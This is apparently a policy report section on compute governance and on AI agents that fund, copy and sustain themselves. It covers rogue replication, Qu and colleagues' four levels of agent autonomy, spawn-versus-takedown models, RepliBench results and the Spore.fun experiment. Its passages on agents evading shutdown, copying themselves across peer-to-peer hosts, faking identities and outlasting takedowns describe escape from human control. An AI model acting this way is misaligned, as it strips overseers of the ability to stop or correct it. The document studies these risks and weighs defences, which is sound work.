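Even a finished rule might not cover the peer-to-peer markets. A person who rents one GPU would fall below any limit designed for large models. On Akash, the customer pays from an anonymous wallet and rents from an independent owner, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the machine's owner, the company behind the website, or nobody must check customers. If they followed the US approach to cryptocurrency, which puts the duty on exchanges, they would regulate companies such as io.net.

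Location checks have made more progress, but they are meant to stop smuggling to China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. That same month, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

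The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways of checking, including inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

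In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the Act becomes law to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the Act mentions only "periodic" inspections, which would give an owner time to prepare. Rahman's proposal for short-notice inspections avoids this problem.

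The committee's version covers chips that companies export or that change hands abroad, and requires checks only on whether they have gone somewhere forbidden. It would not require records of who rents a chip or what they run on it. A GPU in an approved country could take part in any decentralised run without breaking this law, and one that never left the United States would not need a location check.

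A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would reward people who report illegal exports. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants could receive 10 to 30% of the fines, and that officials would have to begin formally investigating any credible report within 60 days. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives. It closely resembles Rahman's whistleblower proposal, which also includes a second programme for unauthorised training that neither bill mentions.

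### The case for decentralisation

Supporters of decentralised AI want to remove central control, so that a handful of companies, or the governments with power over them, can't decide who uses AI and for what. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap models with many owners could protect people and countries from becoming economically and politically dependent on a few suppliers. By mid-2025 investors had put around $145 million into the best-known companies in the field.

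The runs so far have spread control only a little, because the companies that organised them still made the important decisions.

Privacy is another possible benefit. People and companies hold far more data than they are willing to give to an AI developer, including conversations, recordings from security cameras and measurements from cars. If training ran where the data is stored, the owners would not have to hand it over, and hospitals or governments in different countries could train a model together without sending records across a border. Federated averaging began with this idea in 2016. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training may have a real advantage over data centres here. But the large open runs have barely tested the idea. Covenant-72B, for example, was trained mostly on ordinary web pages.

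Supporters of the argument that nobody should be able to withdraw access can point to what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

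The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it had seen only a narrow example, in which the model found minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The decision had cut off customers for 18 days, and they could neither see the reasons for it nor challenge it.

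This illustrates how much people depend on one company and one government. But the customers could have protected themselves by running any open-weight model on their own hardware, including one trained in a data centre. Decentralised training would be essential only if companies stopped releasing strong open models.

Anthropic was able to disable the models quickly because it controlled every copy. If the danger had been real and serious, that control would have protected people. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, as long as they follow a clear and fair legal process. If models ran on a network that nobody could shut down, governments could not enforce an order to block them, even a justified one.

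### How soon it matters

Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about decentralised training were overstated. Only large technology and cloud companies can yet afford to build many small data centres. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent a lot of computing power. Linking the sites with fast cables would take construction work that is hard to hide. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said that training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible.

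This argument has held up well for the most advanced models. Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised runs to catch up with the largest ones this decade. Kryś and colleagues also expect the big companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful method that the decentralised projects invent, so they think export controls on chips will remain useful. The point about cables is weaker than it was, since Covenant-72B needed no purpose-built cables.

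Reinforcement learning may weaken the argument further, because the machines that generate answers need to communicate very little. Transformer raised this possibility, and Erdil said that nobody understood it well. INTELLECT-2 later showed that strangers' machines could generate the answers.

Others doubt that governments can keep control of computing power at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI hardware is "just distributed computing" and that regulating it would require control over practically all networked computers. The paper takes his argument seriously and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. But the argument applies better to inference and small models than to large training runs, which still need thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers.

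Much of the disagreement is about which models governments need to control. If only the most advanced models are dangerous, decentralised training is a distant problem, because a few large companies will be the ones making those models for years. But if models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help an amateur make a biological weapon, a decentralised network that reaches that level is a problem even if the companies reached it first. Epoch AI expects decentralised training runs to be not far behind the leaders, and concludes that this limits the sizes of model that governments can regulate by monitoring data centres.

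## AI agents that pay for or take over their own computers

Laws on AI mostly put duties on whoever trains a model or offers it to the public. This assumes that officials can find somebody responsible, but for some AI agents there may be no such person. An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as browsing websites, running code and making payments. Normally a person or company pays for the computers it runs on and can stop it at any time. In 2024 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, described a threat called "rogue replication", in which agents outside anyone's control get money and computers, copy themselves to more machines and evade attempts to shut them down.

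An agent could end up with nobody controlling it even if it never escaped. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that a developer might release an agent to make money or as an experiment, then lose interest. Hu and Fangting add that an owner might die or lose the keys to the agent's wallet. The blockchain doesn't record the owner's death, so the agent keeps trading and paying its bills.

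Qu and colleagues consider only agents that keep the goal their developer gave them, such as earning money. An agent told to earn as much as possible might copy itself because two copies earn more than one. The danger therefore doesn't depend on an AI system that fears death or dislikes people.

### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues' "self-sovereign" agent has four properties. It works without human supervision (operational independence) and obtains and spends its own money and computing power (resource autonomy). It can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily stop it (persistence), and it changes its methods when conditions change (adaptive capability). Qu and colleagues describe four levels of agent, each of which adds one of these properties.

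| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its passwords |
| 2 | Earn enough to pay for itself | The host closes its account, however much money it has |
| 3 | Start copies on other machines and pass its data to them | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Change its own methods and code | The same as at level 3, against an agent that adapts to countermeasures |

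An agent might not go through the levels in this order. The Conficker worm needed no income to spread to millions of computers, because it used them without paying. An agent that broke into machines could also skip level 2. A 2026 research paper examines worms driven by AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that year that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests.

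Most hijacked computers would be of limited use to such an agent, though. A typical home computer can send spam but doesn't have enough memory to run a strong language model. The agent would need to break into expensive servers, whose owners are more likely to notice, or buy access to a model from somebody else, in which case it would still need money.

### When income covers running costs

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected income over some period, $\mathbb{E}[R]$, is at least as large as its costs:

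$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

An agent's costs are inference, other paid tools, rented computers and storage, payment fees, and work wasted on failures. Suppose an agent attempts ten small jobs a day and a client pays $40 for each acceptable result. The table compares an agent that succeeds at one job in ten with an agent that succeeds at one in twenty. All the figures are invented.

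| Dollars per day | 10% of jobs accepted | 5% of jobs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 20 |
| Inference | 14 | 14 |
| Other tools | 4 | 4 |
| Computer and storage | 3 | 3 |
| Payment fees | 1 | 1 |
| Wasted work | 6 | 6 |
| **Surplus or loss** | **+12** | **−8** |

If the less successful agent starts with $240, it runs out of money after 30 days and its host switches it off.

At the price that the inference service Chutes charged in March 2026, $14 buys about 100 million tokens, but the company that sells them can refuse to serve the agent. To avoid depending on such a company, the agent would have to run its own copy of a model. If a strong open model needs a server with eight GPUs at $2 an hour each, that costs $384 a day, or 27 times the $14. The successful agent in the table has only $26 a day left for inference, so about 15 such agents would have to share the server to break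 even, assuming it could handle all their requests.

### When new copies start faster than old ones disappear

At level 3, Qu and colleagues' condition is that new copies start at a higher rate than defenders remove old ones:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Money connects this condition to the previous one. Suppose that a new copy needs $240 for deposits and its first few weeks of expenses. An agent with a surplus of $12 a day can pay for one every 20 days, so if the copies pool their earnings, each finances 0.05 new copies per day. If each copy survives for 40 days on average, defenders remove 0.025 of the copies per day. Starting with ten copies, the expected number after $t$ days is

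$$n(t) = 10\,e^{(\lambda_{\text{spawn}} - \lambda_{\text{takedown}})\,t}$$

| Average survival of a copy | New copies per copy per day | Removals per copy per day | Expected copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 0.05 | 0.025 | 45 |
| 20 days | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 10 days | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the group falls to about one copy after 46 days and probably dies out soon afterwards, even though every copy makes a profit while it runs. Defenders don't have to make the agents unprofitable if they can find them before the agents have paid for their replacements.

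A small group can also die out by bad luck when the condition holds. If copies start and disappear independently, the chance that a group of $n$ copies eventually dies out is

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_{\text{takedown}}}{\lambda_{\text{spawn}}}\right)^{n}$$

The figures in the first row give 50% for a single copy and about 0.1% for ten. But real takedowns often aren't independent. If all the copies buy inference from one company, that company can stop them all in a day.

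Growth would slow down too, because the copies would compete for the same jobs and push down the price.

Qu and colleagues describe groups in which every copy of an AI agent has its own wallet, groups that share one with the developer, and a mixture in which each copy pays the developer a kind of tax. With separate wallets, a copy that defenders remove after 19 days hasn't yet saved enough for a replacement. A shared wallet lets the other copies use its savings, but the developer can leave the whole group without funds by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, since developers have more reason to build them.

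### What a peer-to-peer network adds

An agent could rent an ordinary cloud server, but the cloud company would normally have a customer's name and payment details, and a single shutdown order to the company could end every copy of the agent there. On a peer-to-peer market, the copies could run on machines that belong to many owners in different countries, so an order to one owner would not stop the copies on the other owners' machines.

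The markets also check customers less, and an agent can open an anonymous wallet just as a person can. Allen and colleagues name "unstoppable autonomous agents" as a possible danger of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but treat how realistic they are as a research question. Others see such agents as a goal. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a design in which agents spend part of their earnings on rented GPUs, access to models and the labour of other agents. The design also lets an agent's wallet enforce daily spending limits or require approval for some payments, which would leave a person with some control.

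An agent running in a trusted execution environment, a type of sealed hardware, can create the keys to its own wallet and store them where neither the machine's owner nor the person who launched the agent can read them. If a court ordered that person to hand over the money in the wallet, they might be unable to. But the machine's owner can still switch the agent off, and people with physical access have broken this kind of protection before.

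Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on a blockchain stops when it runs out of money, and that anyone can restart it years later by sending money to its wallet. This is true of the part stored on the blockchain, but the language model would have to run on another machine, and the service that provided it might no longer exist by then.

A peer-to-peer network doesn't supply the weights of closed models, so an agent that uses one still depends on the company that runs it. An open model would usually be several months behind closed ones, and the strongest open models need more memory than most machines on the network have. A market for renting computers also doesn't provide the agent with income, so it still has to find customers, many of whom use websites that check the identity of anyone they pay.

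### Tests of the separate steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tests cover four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and staying on those machines. One type of task requires the model to buy computing power from a cloud company, and another requires it to pass the identity checks that financial services use.

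AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models were strongest at getting money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto machines and keeping their access.

A real agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The real chance could be lower, because the later steps are harder and the tests simplify the real tasks, or higher, because an agent might be able to try again after some failures. AISI judged that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and found no evidence that models tried to copy themselves without being told to.

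These results cover models released up to October 2025. Newer models are probably better at these tasks, since they are much better at other long tasks.

### Earnings on freelance work

The clearest evidence of that improvement comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations and data analysis. Most came from freelancers, who supplied the client's instructions, the finished work and the price. The median price was $200 and the average $633. The researchers gave the agents the same instructions, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

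The best agent, Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of the projects. Its successful work was worth $1,720 at the freelancers' prices, out of a possible $143,991, or about $7 for each project it attempted. No client paid the agents. Nearly half of all the agents' results were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and about one in six had damaged or unusable files. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and collecting data.

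In July 2026, newer models did much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the success rates in the table and the most each agent could spend on a project. Multiplying the success rate by a project's price gives the average income per attempt.

| Model | Success rate | Income per attempt at the average price | Income per attempt at the median price | Spending limit |
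|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |

(Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5, which makes little difference.)

If the agents spent their whole budget on every project, only Opus 4.8 would make a profit at the average price, and only slightly. At the median price, all three would lose money. The organisers set the limits so that most projects would finish below them, so the agents' actual costs were lower and some might have broken even. But the successful projects may have paid less than average. Manus, for example, succeeded in 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money.

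An agent could improve its chances by taking only the kinds of job it does well. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. But it would also have to recognise which results were good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human judges, and it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. An agent that relied on a similar check would send clients nearly two bad results for every good one, and would soon have trouble finding new clients.

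Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required talking to the client. A real freelancer also has to find customers, ask what they want, make changes and get them to pay.

There are a few reports of agents earning money outside tests. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim on LinkedIn that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a company's claim that its model can run an agent for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. Together these figures would leave about $32 before other expenses. But they come from two unrelated systems, and one good week doesn't show that the income would last.

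### Spore.fun

In December 2024, the team behind Phala Network, which rents out computers with trusted execution environments, launched Spore.fun, an experiment in which each agent had its own wallet and an account on the social network X. The agent created a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency token bought mainly for speculation, promoted it online, and paid for its computing with the proceeds. If the total value of its token reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly different settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to delete itself.

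In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced payments on the blockchain and interviewed two of the developers. The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve, which together produced six more. The six agents in this third generation had an average of 0.67 offspring each, and the four in the fourth generation had an average of 0.25, leaving one agent in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were gone and only the original agent was left.

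However, that agent's token had a total value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000. The money in the wallet would cover 13 years of running costs at a dollar an hour, if it kept its value. A single lucky success could therefore replace the steady income that agents have trouble earning from ordinary work. Another agent, Truth Terminal, got $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Few other agents are likely to get money this way, because both depended on public curiosity about something new.

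Spore.fun's agents also needed a lot of human help. Automated traders bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared, which ruined the first launches, and the developers had to change the launch procedure twice. The developers could also stop any agent with a kill switch. X limited daily posts and could suspend accounts it considered manipulative. X users found that they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the insult many times, because the agent stored every message it received.

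The experiment does show that copies of an agent can quickly come to behave differently. Adam and Eve ran identical code, but after about two weeks of different conversations, Adam was posting against human involvement in the design of its offspring, while Eve was posting in favor of it. Hu and Rong attribute this to the messages in each agent's memory and to chance, not to conscious intentions. Someone who released many copies could struggle to predict what each would do.

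As far as is publicly known, no AI agent had kept itself running without human help by December 2026. Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April that no fully self-sovereign agent existed. Spore.fun's original agent had the money to pay for itself, but its developers maintained the system and could shut it down. Models have passed simplified tests of many of the steps involved, but nobody has publicly shown an agent completing all of them in the real world and then continuing for months. A secret attempt might remain unknown, since its developer would have little reason to announce it.

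### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics can point out that self-sustaining agents would have to compete with agents that people own. A company can run a better model, check its work and deal with dissatisfied clients. If agents become good at some kind of work, many companies will sell it, and the price will probably fall close to the cost of running the agent. An agent without an owner would then have little money left to copy itself, even if it worked much better than today's agents.

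Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its income could discover that fraud or spam earns more than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. But human criminals can use the same AI models, and they also have bank accounts, accomplices and experience. To make crime much worse, an ownerless agent would need some advantage over them, such as having nobody for the police to arrest.

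Hardware could also become harder to access. If rogue agents did serious damage, governments and companies would have a strong reason to watch who rents powerful GPUs. This would be slow work, because many companies and universities already own servers with eight such GPUs, and a strong model may need only one or two of them.

Qu and colleagues reply that central control can make such agents rarer but can't rule them out, because the agents can spread over many providers and countries. They argue that legal liability is also not enough, because it won't deter someone who acts anonymously or wants to cause harm. They add that even a few agents could matter, as early computer viruses and botnets did. This is a reasonable case for preparing, but it doesn't show that the agents would be dangerous. Conficker remained on nearly a million computers for six years and did little damage for most of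 that time. An agent that barely earns its running costs could also be hard to remove without mattering much.

### Limits on money, machines and models

An agent has to deal with many companies that could refuse it. Cryptocurrency exchanges can block its funds when it tries to convert them, and companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze the tokens it holds. Freelance websites can demand proof of identity before they pay. Hosts can look for unusual patterns, such as an account that automatically rents many machines. Companies that sell inference can cut off an agent when they find evidence of fraud, although this won't affect an agent that runs its own copy of an open model.

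Identity checks are weaker than they seem, because an agent might pass them itself or hire a person to do it. Hu and Fangting imagine a future rule requiring every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. In their story, an agent uses false documents and hired helpers to invent an owner, and then inherits itself. Stricter checks only make a convincing false identity more valuable.

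A check that an agent can pass may still be useful if it adds enough to the cost of a new copy. In the example above, a group whose copies survived for 40 days kept growing because a new copy cost $240. If identity checks and deposits raised the cost to $480, each copy would pay for only 0.025 new ones per day. Defenders remove copies at the same rate, so the group would stop growing.

Developers can also train models to refuse illegal work. Qu and colleagues think this would reduce the risk but not remove it, because an agent may spend a long time under pressure to earn money, with nobody watching. People can also easily remove the safeguards from open models, the kind an independent agent is most likely to run.

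An agent may have no owner to sue, so the law could put obligations on its money. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could freeze or seize its funds, and that it might have to carry insurance or post a bond. They consider giving agents a limited legal status for this purpose, similar to a company's. But they warn that developers could use full legal personhood to avoid responsibility, so people who knowingly help or profit from an agent should remain liable.

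If a group of agents did spread widely, defenders would need to act together. If 50 copies were running, growing at the rate in the first row of the earlier table, and hosts removed 90% of them in one day, the remaining five would have only about a 3% chance of dying out, and the group would be back to 50 after about three months. The effect would last longer if exchanges and token companies froze the group's savings on the same day, model providers refused its requests, and hosts kept looking for new copies. A similar coordinated takedown worked against the Gameover ZeuS botnet, but a level 4 agent, unlike that botnet's fixed program, could change its methods during the takedown.
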